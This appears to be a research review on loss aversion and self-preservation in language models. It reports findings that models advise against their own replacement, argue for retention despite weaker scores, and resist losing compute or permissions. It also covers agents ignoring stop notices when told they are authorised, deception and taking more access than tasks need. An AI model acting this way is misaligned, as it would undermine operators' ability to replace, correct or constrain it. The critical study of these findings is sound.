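An experiment with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, tested whether models copy choices that reveal no preference. The prompt stated that the two had exactly the same value. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, so they must have liked Tenits better. In the other, they preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equally good. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. Both models favoured the currency that people had chosen, and they did so about as strongly in the second version as in the first. (Other sessions reversed the names.)

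The second version gives slightly more information than it appears to, because the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader could reasonably take the examples that followed as illustrations of a preference for Tenits. The models also made the popular choice less often when it meant accepting a lower value. In 37.5% of sessions with the first version, the model took a sure 10 units in the popular currency but not in the other. This fell to 17% when the sure amount was 5 units, half the value of the lottery.

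### Papers on loss aversion as prompts

In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih prompted the model with a real abstract from one of the three recent meta-analyses of human loss aversion, followed by the coin-toss questions. In control sessions without an abstract, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09.

| Abstract in the prompt | Human λ it reports | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
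| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The third abstract, by Walasek and colleagues, reports a λ of 1.31 and led to results between these two. Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave GPT-4o the full papers, and the effect was weaker. λ was 1.52 with the paper by Brown and colleagues and 1.08 with the one by Yechiam and Zeif.

Qwen followed the made-up experiment more closely than GPT-4o did, but the abstracts affected Qwen much less than they affected GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the made-up experiment supplied an answer to each question, which a model could copy. An abstract reports only a general tendency, from which a model has to infer an answer to a specific bet, such as one to win $6 or lose $5.

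The main objection to this experiment is that the prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", which consisted of the abstract and the lotteries. A model given only a coin toss and a report that people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains can comply by answering as those people would. Its answers would then show that it follows instructions, but little about whether it has picked up a bias. The control sessions had neither the abstract nor the instruction, so either could have contributed to the difference between 1.09 and 1.79. Comparing the abstracts with each other avoids this problem because the instruction was the same each time, but obedience could still explain the whole difference.

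The made-up experiment is better evidence because its prompt didn't restrict the model to the report. But the report came immediately before the questions and concerned the same bets, so it may have acted as a hint about the expected answer. A stronger test would put the abstract in the prompt for an unrelated reason, such as a request to correct its spelling, and then offer the coin tosses. It would also include a control abstract on another subject with the same instruction.

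Yechiam and Tarabeih go further and suggest that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since models learn from the papers. Their experiments changed the prompt, not the training data, and the control result counts against this claim. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many accounts of people weighing losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet its λ was only 1.09 when the prompt contained no report. Those accounts were evidently not enough to make the model strongly loss averse by default.

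### When context matters most

Yechiam and Tarabeih also had GPT-4o answer all six coin tosses at once instead of one after another. The report about other people then affected its answer only for the break-even toss, where neither answer loses money on average. The joint condition had a similar effect on the ratings by Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano. In both studies, models relied more on the amounts and less on other influences when they were shown the whole range of amounts.

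*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in an investment portfolio task. A model's ranking of its options was fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences was not, and this instability showed only when two options were almost equally attractive. A λ near 1 is easy to shift for the same reason. Most of the questions that determine it offer two almost equally attractive options, so a small change in the prompt can change several answers.

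Qwen gave up a bet worth $1 on average after the loss-averse report, so close calls do not explain everything. Still, the two studies together suggest why researchers have found λ values near 1 with plain prompts. A model that can compare amounts and has nothing to imitate may mostly calculate. Loss aversion tends to appear when the prompt includes a pattern of loss-averse behaviour or a character who would behave that way. A working agent often has such material in its context, such as a client's anxious emails or a record of a predecessor's cautious decisions, so the λ measured with plain prompts may be a poor guide to what it will do.

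### Recognising a famous experiment

A model might also reproduce a human pattern from memory because it recognises the experiment, even if the prompt contains no report of that pattern. Researchers can test this by changing the story and the numbers while keeping the problem's structure. If the model has memorised the published result, the effect should shrink without the familiar details.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) combined this test with a second one, in which some prompts named the psychological effect under study and others presented the same task as routine work. The framing experiment used either the textbook problem about a disease outbreak or an invented one about a logistics failure. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Each figure is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.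 The figure for people is about 0.50.

| | Textbook problem | Invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| Effect not named | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Effect named | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Without the name, the model almost always took the safe option under both wordings, but with it, the model showed a larger framing effect than people do. The model can't simply have been recalling published figures, because the effect was larger in the invented problem, which has none. It may instead have learned that people in framing experiments play safe with gains and gamble with losses, and followed that pattern once the prompt indicated such an experiment. The increase from 0.62 to 0.79 is less certain, since it is based on one textbook problem and one invented problem.

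A conformity experiment may show a model recalling a known study. Llama 3.3 70B was told that it was cooperative and was taking part in a replication of Solomon Asch's study, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. The model went along with the wrong answer 46% of the time, but only 4% of the time when strings of symbols replaced the lines. The symbols were also harder for the Llama models to judge on their own, so recall is not the only possible explanation.

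Naming an effect in the prompt does not always make a model show it. gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whether or not the prompt named it. Those prompts also stated that stopping was more cost-effective, which gave a clear reason to stop even when the effect was named.

Bose did not test the framing problem under a wrong name, such as by calling it a study of conformity. That test would help show whether the framing effect depends on the particular name or whether announcing any psychology experiment is enough to trigger it. The study also included no coin tosses, so it can't show whether the words "loss aversion" would raise a model's λ.

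Recognition can't explain every human-like result. The six conversational models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed large framing effects, including in newly written scenarios, although gpt-oss-120B showed none without the name. Recall also doesn't explain the ratings of gains and losses, because a model that repeated the published human results would have rated the two about equally, and most of the models did not.

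### Training on human feedback

Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. Bini and colleagues conjecture that models pick up human preferences this way, but this is untested, and newer models also differ from older ones in their training text and design.

People who rate chatbot answers usually judge whether they are helpful, accurate and polite, and seldom whether a model should accept a bet on a coin toss. This is one reason to doubt that human feedback directly affects such choices. It could still affect them indirectly, for instance if raters favour cautious financial advice and the model extends that caution to its own bets.

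The closest experiment concerns an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of examples and on the other's. They then measured 32 biases, including loss aversion and status-quo bias. Models that shared the same initial training had more similar results than models that shared examples, which suggests that the examples did not create the biases.

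Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are close to each other and far from other groups. Grouping the models by initial training gave 0.10, and grouping them by examples gave 0.03. The first score was significantly better than chance but still low, so the groups overlapped a great deal. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. The analysis pools all 32 biases and does not establish where loss aversion in particular comes from. The researchers also did not test training on human feedback.

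Other evidence is mixed. The base model's preference for gains suggests that some asymmetries exist before any chatbot training, but Cheung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 preferred inaction only after such training. Ge and colleagues compared Olmo's training stages but did not isolate human feedback, so their comparison does not settle the matter.

Further training can change a model's attitude to risk when that is its purpose. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that training on example answers, or on pairs of better and worse answers, reliably moved models towards a chosen attitude, while instructions in the prompt did not. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also describes training an open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance with high precision. Yechiam and Tarabeih did find large effects from prompts, but the tasks differ, and it is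 easier to push a model towards caution than to make all its choices fit a specified formula.

Some training methods draw on prospect theory, which could cause confusion about whether they make models loss averse. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes methods by Ethayarajh and colleagues that count an answer as a gain or a loss relative to a reference model and weight the two differently. This asymmetry determines how much the model learns from good and bad answers during training. It is no particular reason to expect the finished model to weigh its own losses more heavily than its gains.

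Testing the conjecture would require two copies of one model that differ only in whether they received human feedback. A third copy could learn only from ratings of financial advice. Researchers could give all three the same unnamed lotteries, with new amounts and no description of how people behave. If only the third copy became more loss averse, the cause would be the type of material the raters judged, and ordinary human feedback would be an unlikely source of the human-like choices that Bini and colleagues observed.

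## Keeping a role or being replaced

A company can replace a chatbot with another system, whereas a chatbot can't drink from a mug or spend its winnings. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models to advise on whether to make such a replacement, once as the system that would lose its role and once as the system that would gain it. They designed the experiment to detect self-preservation, but it is also the closest test so far of whether a model weighs losing a role more heavily than gaining one.

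### The same scores from both sides

In each scenario, a company uses one AI system and considers replacing it with another. The prompts give both systems' scores on three to five standard tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and medical knowledge. The new system's average is up to 5 points higher. The prompt identifies the model as the installed system in one session and as the proposed replacement in another, with the same scores in both. Each prompt ends with a question about what the company should do.

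A program generated 1,000 scenarios by combining different scores with many wordings of the roles and questions. Some questions ask whether to switch and others ask whether to keep the current system, which limits the effect of a general tendency to answer "no". Each pair of answers has four possible outcomes.

| Advice as the installed system | Advice as the replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
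| Switch | Switch | Upgrade consensus |
| Keep | Keep | Legacy consensus |
| Keep | Switch | Self-preservation |
| Switch | Keep | Self-deprecation |

The self-preservation rate (SPR) is the share of scenarios with the third outcome:

SPR = (scenarios with "keep" as installed and "switch" as replacement) / (all scenarios)

The SPR measures consistency, not whether the advice is good. A company might sensibly reject a 1-point improvement because switching takes time and money, and a model that rejects it in both roles adds nothing to the SPR. Ordinary status-quo bias doesn't add to it either, because the installed system is the status quo in both sessions.

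A model that always followed the scores would have an SPR of zero, but one that answered at random would have an SPR of 25%. Subtracting the self-deprecation rate corrects for this:

net effect of the role = SPR − self-deprecation rate

The net effect is the share of "keep" answers when the model is the installed system minus the share when it is the replacement. This is the same calculation as in the mug exchange experiments, with the role in place of the mug. A model that answers at random has a net effect of zero.

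### Results for 23 models

| SPR | Models |
|---|---|
| Above 60% | Grok 4 Fast without reasoning (77.7%), Mistral Nemo (76.9%), Qwen3-30B-Instruct (76.6%), Llama 3.1 8B (66.2%), GPT-5.2 Chat (61.3%) |
| 40% to 60% | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct (56.6%), gpt-oss-20b (54.8%), gpt-oss-120b (51.5%), DeepSeek-R1 (51.1%), GPT-5 Mini (45.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale (44.2%), Qwen3-8B (41.6%) |
| 25% to 40% | DeepSeek-V3.2 (39.5%), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (39.5%), Qwen3-30B-Thinking (33.2%), GPT-5 Chat (31.8%), GPT-5 Nano (28.6%), Llama 3.3 70B (28.5%), Phi-4 (27.5%) |
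| Below 25% | GPT-5.1 Chat (20.3%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (18.5%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.7%) |

According to the abstract, most instruction-tuned models exceed 60%, but only five of the 23 models do, and the median is 41.6%. The rate is not clearly related to how well a model answers difficult science questions. It tripled between GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-5.2 Chat, so a result for one version does not reliably predict the result for the next. Developers have since replaced the leading models in this table with newer ones.

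Migliarini and colleagues report all four outcomes for six of the models. The last column gives the net effect of the role, in percentage points.

| Model | Switch in both roles | Keep in both roles | Self-preservation | Self-deprecation | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.8% | 0.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% | +77.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 22.5% | 0.8% | 76.6% | 0.1% | +76.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.1% | 4.2% | 75.9% | 0.8% | +75.1 |
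| gpt-oss-20b | 41.4% | 2.9% | 54.8% | 0.9% | +53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 1.0% | +32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% | −20.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest SPR, but its role still affected its advice. It recommended switching in 90% of scenarios when it was the installed system and in 70% when it was the replacement, so it tended to recommend the other system. The paper describes self-deprecation as extremely rare and usually the result of a misunderstanding, which doesn't fit a rate of 23.7%. In a regression in the same paper, Claude's role had no significant overall effect, but its effect varied with the size of the performance gap.

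Another experiment supports the idea that Claude was being deferential. The researchers gave each model its real name and published scores, and offered it real competitors as replacements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly all of them, at rates between 72% and 100%. It even accepted a version of GPT-5 that had scored 68.6% on the science questions, although Claude had scored 83.4%. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's low SPR may reflect misplaced deference instead of good judgement.

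Other models preferred replacements from their own developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, even though Claude had stronger scores. The researchers call this tribalism. A more ordinary explanation is that a company already using Google's systems may find another Google model easier to install. The experiment didn't reverse the roles, so it can't rule this out.

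### What raises and lowers the rate

Reasoning lowered the SPR in every direct comparison. For gpt-oss-20b, the SPR fell from 69.8% at the low reasoning setting to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. Turning reasoning on in Qwen3-8B reduced its SPR from 85.6% to 41.6%. However, DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and still had an SPR of 51.1%.

The researchers also added sentences to the prompts of three models.

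| Added to the prompt | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| A competing model is answering the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| The rejected system will be shut down for good | 78.0% | 23.9% | 50.9% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
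| Willingly accept replacement by a superior model | 32.1% | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% | 56.7% |
| This is an evaluation of your self-preservation instincts | 83.0% | 24.6% | 57.7% |

The results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking are unreliable, because its SPR had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across five runs of the unchanged prompt. Most of the changes in its column are no larger than that. The other two models varied less across runs.

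Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the installed model (the same model after further training) lowered the rate in all three. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in their identity. But a fine-tuned version is also likely to work with the company's existing software, which removes a practical objection to switching. A neutral adviser given the same description might also become more willing to switch, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

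The order to accept replacement had the largest effect, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct still had an SPR of 32.1%. The researchers see this as a sign of a robust drive that competes with instructions. It may also reflect a conflict between the order and the rest of the prompt, which described the model as the company's trusted system and asked it to comment on its own replacement.

In a further test, the installed system was known to produce unsafe code more often than the replacement, but the two were otherwise equally capable. The SPR fell from 54.7% to 36.8% for gpt-oss-20b and from 64.2% to 47.6% for Gemma 3 12B. It also fell for Qwen3-8B, but rose slightly for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, and by 13 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The large drops in some models contradict the paper's description of the bias as unaffected by what is at stake.

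### Did the models know it was a test?

A model that recognises a test might hide a preference for keeping its role. One model wrote in its reasoning that the question could be a trick and that, as the installed system, it might be biased towards staying. Migliarini and colleagues searched the models' answers and reasoning for similar phrases and found them in fewer than 1% of outputs for most models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the clearest exception, mentioning a conflict of interest or its own bias in 42.6% of outputs. Its low SPR could mean that it noticed the conflict and corrected for it, or that it gave the answer it thought the testers wanted.

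The researchers then changed the internal activations of two models to suppress their awareness of being tested. If awareness had been hiding self-preservation, the SPR should have risen. It hardly changed in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B (56.7% to 56.2%) and fell in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, though Qwen3's results vary too much to support a firmer conclusion. The evidence that awareness did not distort the results is modest because neither model's responses had often referred to the test before the change. Strengthening awareness in Nemotron lowered its SPR to 39.9%, so a model that is often aware of being tested could look less self-interested than it is.

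Naming the behaviour had a different effect. Qwen3-30B-Instruct had a higher SPR when the prompt mentioned its "self-preservation instincts". Bose similarly found that naming the framing effect made gpt-oss-120B show it. In both cases, the model may have produced the behaviour that the prompt suggested.

### The neutral judge

An SPR of 55% doesn't show which of the two roles distorted the model's advice. The model may have been too reluctant to recommend a switch when it was the installed system, or too ready to recommend one when it was the replacement. Migliarini and colleagues therefore added a third version, in which the model compares the same scores as a neutral judge. Because the judge has no role to keep or gain, researchers can use its answers to separate ordinary caution about switching from an effect of the role.

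When the performance gap was small, the judge often recommended keeping the current system. It recommended the new one more often as the gap grew. In most of the models tested this way, the judge's curve lay between those of the two roles. The replacement recommended itself almost as soon as it had any advantage, while the installed system recommended against being replaced until the gap was very large.

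The researchers also measured how often each role agreed with the judge about the same scenario, on a scale from −1 to +1. The table converts these scores to percentages.

| Model | Installed system agrees with judge | Replacement agrees with judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 32% | 87% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 68% | 74% |

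(A sixth row, for Qwen3-8B, gives 22% and 81%. The two roles must then have disagreed in at least 59% of scenarios, which is hard to square with an SPR of 41.6%. The row may come from the version with reasoning off, which had an SPR of 85.6%.)

The researchers conclude from these figures that the installed role causes most of the inconsistency in the models with the highest rates. When the two roles give the same advice, the judge agrees with both or with neither, so any difference between the columns comes from scenarios where the roles disagree. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the difference is about 55 points and the roles disagreed in 77% of scenarios, so the judge agreed with the replacement in about 86% of the disagreements. The same calculation gives 77% for gpt-oss-20b and 74% for Mistral Nemo, but only 58% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and roughly 55% for Gemma.

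The curves weaken this conclusion. At small gaps, the judge for gpt-oss-20b mostly sided with the installed system, so the replacement departed from neutral advice. At larger gaps, the installed system departed from it instead. Which role is responsible for most of the inconsistency therefore depends on the mix of small and large gaps in the scenarios. Testing the same models on a benchmark with gaps of no more than 1 point could have led to the opposite conclusion.

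High agreement also doesn't show that the replacement was judging the scores well. As the replacement, Qwen3-30B-Instruct recommended switching in 99% of scenarios, so a program that always answered "switch" would have agreed with the judge about as often. The replacement was right whenever the gap was large enough because it almost always recommended switching.

The judge isn't a perfect control either. Some of its prompts ask for an "objective standpoint" or call it an external evaluator, while the installed system's prompts never ask for objectivity. The request for objectivity could explain part of the difference between them.

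### Loss aversion over a role

If models are loss averse about roles, the installed system should depart further from neutral advice than the replacement does. Suppose the judge recommends switching when the gap exceeds k points. Suppose also that a model values gaining the role as much as r points of performance, and that losing it counts λ times as heavily. Then

the replacement recommends itself when the gap is above k − r

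the installed system accepts replacement when the gap is above k + λr

With k = 2, r = 1 and λ = 1, a model recommends switching when the gap exceeds 1 point if it is the replacement, but only when the gap exceeds 3 points if it is the installed system. Every scenario with a gap between 1 and 3 points counts towards the SPR, even though this model weighs gaining and losing a role equally. A high SPR therefore doesn't require loss aversion. If the gaps were spread evenly from 0 to 5 points, a model with r = 1 and λ = 2 would have an SPR of 60%, and so would a model with r = 1.5 and λ = 1.

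The three curves can separate these cases, because

λ = (installed system's threshold − judge's threshold) / (judge's threshold − replacement's threshold)

The paper doesn't include this calculation, and the benchmark isn't quite suited to it. Most of the models recommended themselves as the replacement in at least 95% of scenarios, so the replacement's threshold is close to zero or below it. The new system was better on average in every scenario, so the results don't show how much worse it could be before the model stopped recommending itself. If the true threshold is well below zero, the formula would overestimate λ. Adding scenarios in which the replacement scores up to 5 points lower would fix this.

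Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, provide evidence on whether models have any such attachment by default. They asked five newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, to approve a plan that would shut them down, delete their parameters and give their work to another system. Either arrangement would meet the company's needs. On average, the models approved replacement by an exact copy 47% of the time and by an unrelated model 58% of the time. If they were attached to their own parameters or preferences, they should have approved the copy more often.

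Individual models differed widely from these averages. Gemma approved both plans every time, while gpt-oss-120b usually declined to answer. Muse-Glimmer-30B approved an unrelated replacement 93% of the time but a copy only 16% of the time, possibly because exchanging a system for an identical one has no benefit.

Hao and Ho then trained the models on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters or its preferences, but expressed no wish to survive. Models trained to identify with their parameters approved a copy 74% of the time and an unrelated replacement only 18% of the time. For models trained to identify with their preferences, the figures were 84% and 13%. Resistance to replacement depended heavily on what a model had been trained to identify with. This fits the weaker resistance to a fine-tuned successor in the two-role benchmark, although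 all the answers were again choices in imaginary scenarios.

### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

Migliarini and colleagues interpret their results through instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal after a shutdown. On this view, a model could try to keep its role without fearing loss or valuing the role for its own sake.

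The theory doesn't clearly predict what happened in the benchmark. The only goal in the prompts is to serve the company, and the replacement would do that better. A model with only this goal should step aside. It would have a reason to resist only if it also had a goal that its replacement wouldn't share, and the experiment provides no evidence of one.

If the models were protecting their ability to act, the threat of permanent shutdown should have increased their resistance, because it made the consequences of losing more severe. With the threat, the SPR rose by 1.4 points in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and fell in the other two models. This evidence is limited because many of the ordinary prompts already mentioned shutting the system down, so the threat may have added little. Experiments that give a model a task and then try to switch it off test more directly whether models protect their ability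 to act.

### Playing the advocate

The models may simply have been speaking for the side the prompt gave them, which many of the prompts invite. One includes the instruction that the model "must speak as the system described", and another includes the question "Should we fight to retain it?" In one published example, the model's reasoning includes a statement that the new system is better on every test, then a plan to mention stability and integration costs "to argue for retention", so the model seems to have chosen its side before looking for reasons.

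The replacement's behaviour fits this explanation well. A system that the company has never used has no role to lose, yet most of the models praised themselves just as readily in that position. The sentence about a competing model also makes sense as a cue for advocacy. According to that sentence, the company would weigh both systems' answers before deciding, which is how people present a debate. The rate rose by about 5 points in each model.

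Models also take sides when their own future isn't involved. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 summarise 200 Swiss court decisions as a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one of the parties. Another model rated each summary's bias from 0 to 10 by checking what it left out. The attorneys' summaries scored about half a point higher than the judge's, and the prosecutor's only 0.15 points higher, which is consistent with the prosecutor's legal duty to consider both sides. The prompts told the attorneys to present arguments for their clients, so the study shows that models can follow such an instruction, but not that they advocate whenever they have a role.

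Models given a role with something at stake don't always act selfishly. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models assigned to be one of the people sharing resources sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up their share to benefit others. Models may act as people would expect a character in that role to act, and people probably expect a system under review to defend itself more than they expect a fair-minded participant to take the largest share.

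Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, argue that role-play does not explain a related bias, models' preference for themselves. They told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which model they were, sometimes falsely, and asked them to pair model names with good and bad words. The models generally favoured whichever identity the prompt gave them, even when it was an invented model called Kingo. The bias also affected their ratings of job candidates and software. Instructions to be neutral hardly reduced it, and the models linked words like "me" with good words even when the prompt gave them no identity.

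Those last two findings suggest more than just following a prompt. But a preference that moves to an invented identity within one sentence is hard to describe as attachment to something the model already had. The link between "me" and good words could come from human writing, in which people usually speak well of themselves. And in the two-role benchmark, an instruction to put the company first and be objective reduced the SPR of Qwen3-30B-Instruct by 28 points.

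Advocacy seems the best explanation for much of the SPR, because it accounts for behaviour in both roles without assuming a hidden goal. Researchers could test this further with the existing data by comparing scenarios that ask whether to "fight to retain" the system with those that ask only whether the data support a switch. If the SPR were much lower in the second kind, the wording of the question would explain much of the effect.

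### A role with nothing to lose

In the current benchmark, the installed system speaks for one side and stands to lose its role, while the neutral judge does neither. Adding two more roles would separate the effect of speaking for a side from the effect of having a role to lose.

| Role | Speaks for the installed system | Loses its own role if the company switches |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | No | No |
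| Spokesperson | Yes | No |
| Affected reviewer | No | Yes |
| Installed system | Yes | Yes |

The spokesperson could be a separate AI that argues for the installed system and that the company will keep using whichever system it chooses. The affected reviewer could be an AI asked for impartial advice that runs on the installed system's servers and will be removed with them. If models resist the switch because they are playing advocates, the spokesperson should resist about as much as the installed system, and the affected reviewer should give nearly the same advice as the judge. If they resist because they would lose a role, the affected reviewer should resist and the spokesperson should not. Both roles need the same instructions about objectivity as the judge.

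*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used a similar contrast in training. One set of training answers presented the model's continued operation as something that mattered to it. Another set also recommended continued operation, but cited the practical drawbacks of stopping and left out any personal stake. In later conversations about 36 scenarios, the models trained on the first set showed the strongest self-preservation. In one scenario, a university help-desk assistant kept recommending itself after the user had asked only for a short incident note. Training a model to express a personal stake can therefore strengthen its self-advocacy, but this doesn't show whether ordinary models have such a stake.

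If the affected reviewer did resist, researchers could test for loss aversion by adding a reviewer that would gain a role from the switch. The ratio of the two reviewers' departures from the judge's threshold would estimate λ without asking either to argue for a side. To test the instrumental explanation, researchers could give the affected reviewer a long-term goal and vary whether the company's new system would continue to pursue it. A model that resisted only to protect that goal should stop resisting when the new system would pursue it, while a loss-averse model should still be reluctant to leave.

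## Keeping computing power and permissions

A company can add or remove an AI system's processors, tools and permissions one at a time, whereas it either keeps the system in its role or replaces it. An agent that strongly resisted losing these resources would make it harder for operators to take them back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that power-seeking makes it much harder to regain control of a system. Loss aversion could cause such resistance, but so could an accurate estimate of what the agent needs for its work.

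### Diminishing returns can look like loss aversion

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time with 4 processors, 90% with 8 and 95% with 12. If it has 8, its success rate falls by 20 percentage points when the operator removes four and rises by only 5 when the operator adds four. An agent whose only goal is success should therefore resist the loss four times as hard as it seeks the gain. A researcher who used the ratio of these efforts as the loss-aversion coefficient λ would report a value of 4, even though the agent has no loss aversion.

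The ratio comes from the shape of the success curve, and a different task could reverse it. If the data only fit into memory with 12 processors, the success rates with 4, 8 and 12 processors might be 70%, 72% and 95%. Losing four of its eight processors would then lower the agent's success rate by 2 points, while gaining four would raise it by 23. The same agent would make little effort to keep what it had and try hard to get more, giving it an apparent λ of about 0.09.

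Permissions make the problem worse because they often come in whole units. An agent that needs one database for its job and has no use for a second would object to losing access but never ask for more, even with a λ of 1.

### The same change from both ends

A fair test compares the same change in both directions. One agent has 8 processors and states the least it would accept to drop to 4. Another has 4 and states the most it would pay to reach 8. Both prices cover the difference between 4 and 8 processors, so diminishing returns can't create a gap between them.

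Suppose an agent earns 100 credits for each success and is told to finish with as many credits as possible. Its expected earnings are 70 credits with four processors and 90 with eight, so the extra four are worth 20 credits. It should sell them for anything above 20 credits and buy them for anything below 20.

The end states match exactly only if the buyer starts with the price already in its account. At a price of 21 credits, the two agents face these options:

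| | Starts with | Ends with, if it trades |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 8 processors, 100 credits | 4 processors, 121 credits |
| Buyer | 4 processors, 121 credits | 8 processors, 100 credits |

Each agent chooses between the same two combinations. With 4 processors and 121 credits, the expected total is 191, and with 8 processors and 100 credits it is 190. An agent that maximises this total therefore ends with 4 processors wherever it starts. A seller with a λ of 1.1 values the loss of 4 processors at 22 credits, so it refuses the offer of 21 and keeps all 8. A buyer with the same λ also declines to trade and keeps its 4. The final allocation therefore depends on where the agent started, which is the sign of reference dependence that the test is designed to detect.

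At a price of 50, this agent would behave exactly as the maximiser does. The offers must therefore include prices close to 20, such as 19 and 21. Otherwise the test will miss a λ near 1, where the better-supported estimates from coin tosses lie. Both agents should also have to actively confirm their choice, because a preference for doing nothing could otherwise produce the same result.

The gap between the selling and buying prices doesn't give λ directly, because it also depends on whether the buyer counts the credits it spends as a loss. A seller with a λ of 1.5 asks for 30 credits. A buyer with the same λ offers 20 if it treats spending as an ordinary exchange, but only about 13 if it treats it as a loss. The seller's price divided by the buyer's is λ in the first case and λ² in the second. Adding a group of choosers, as in the mug experiment at Simon Fraser University, removes this ambiguity.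 A chooser has no allocation yet and picks between 8 processors and 4 processors plus some credits. It should be indifferent at 20 credits, so the seller's price divided by the chooser's gives λ.

### Ordinary reasons for a gap

Even when the end states match, an agent with no loss aversion could ask for more as a seller than it offers as a buyer, for any of the following reasons. Each reason needs its own control.

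| Possible reason | Control |
|---|---|
| The buyer has too small a budget to offer what the processors are worth | Give the buyer the price in advance |
| Changing the allocation interrupts work | Make the trade before the task begins, and restart the system whatever the agent chooses |
| The agent doubts that it may acquire processors, or that the person asking for them has the right to take them | Have the same operator offer both trades and state that both allocations are approved |
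| The instructions favour saving resources or protecting them | Use identical instructions for both agents, and state how to weigh success against cost |
| The starting allocation looks like expert advice about what the task needs | Tell the agent that a random draw decided it |

If every change of allocation wastes 3 credits' worth of work, a maximiser asks for 23 credits as a seller and offers 17 as a buyer. A researcher who ignored the waste and treated the ratio of these prices as λ² would get a λ of about 1.16, similar to many estimates for language models.

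Authorisation can have a much larger effect. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice asking them not to continue. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the coding agent Claude Code all stopped when they saw it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the agent was authorised, GPT-4o stopped only 20% of the time, while the other two still stopped every time. If only one side of a trade sounded authorised, that difference could easily outweigh any effect of ownership.

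### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have used this matched design for computing power, access or permissions. The nearest attempt is a LessWrong post, *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, on whether models deceive as much to gain resources or power as they do under threat. According to the post, the best-known stories about dangerous AI are mostly about acquisition. A difference in deception between the two cases would be an important finding, but it would be evidence of loss aversion only if both cases had the same two possible outcomes.

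A human experiment by Foster, Nagler and Thornton (2021) comes closer. Participants played several rounds of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. They could then exchange roles at a price. People who already held the dictator's role valued it more, which the researchers describe as a robust endowment effect for power. The effect was smaller among those who had been generous as dictators.

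A similar game would be easy to set up with language models. Two agents could share a pool of processors, with one deciding how to divide them. The agents could then trade the right to decide. The trade would need the same controls, since an agent might also want that right because it expects to divide the processors better than the other agent would.

### Taking more access than a task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models acquire power that their work does not require. It put seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and gave each model 400 maintenance tasks, such as configuring a service or creating a user account. A model could finish each task with limited access, although going further might look useful. An AI judge flagged unnecessary actions by which a model gathered resources, extended its autonomy, preserved itself, changed its environment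 or hid what it did.

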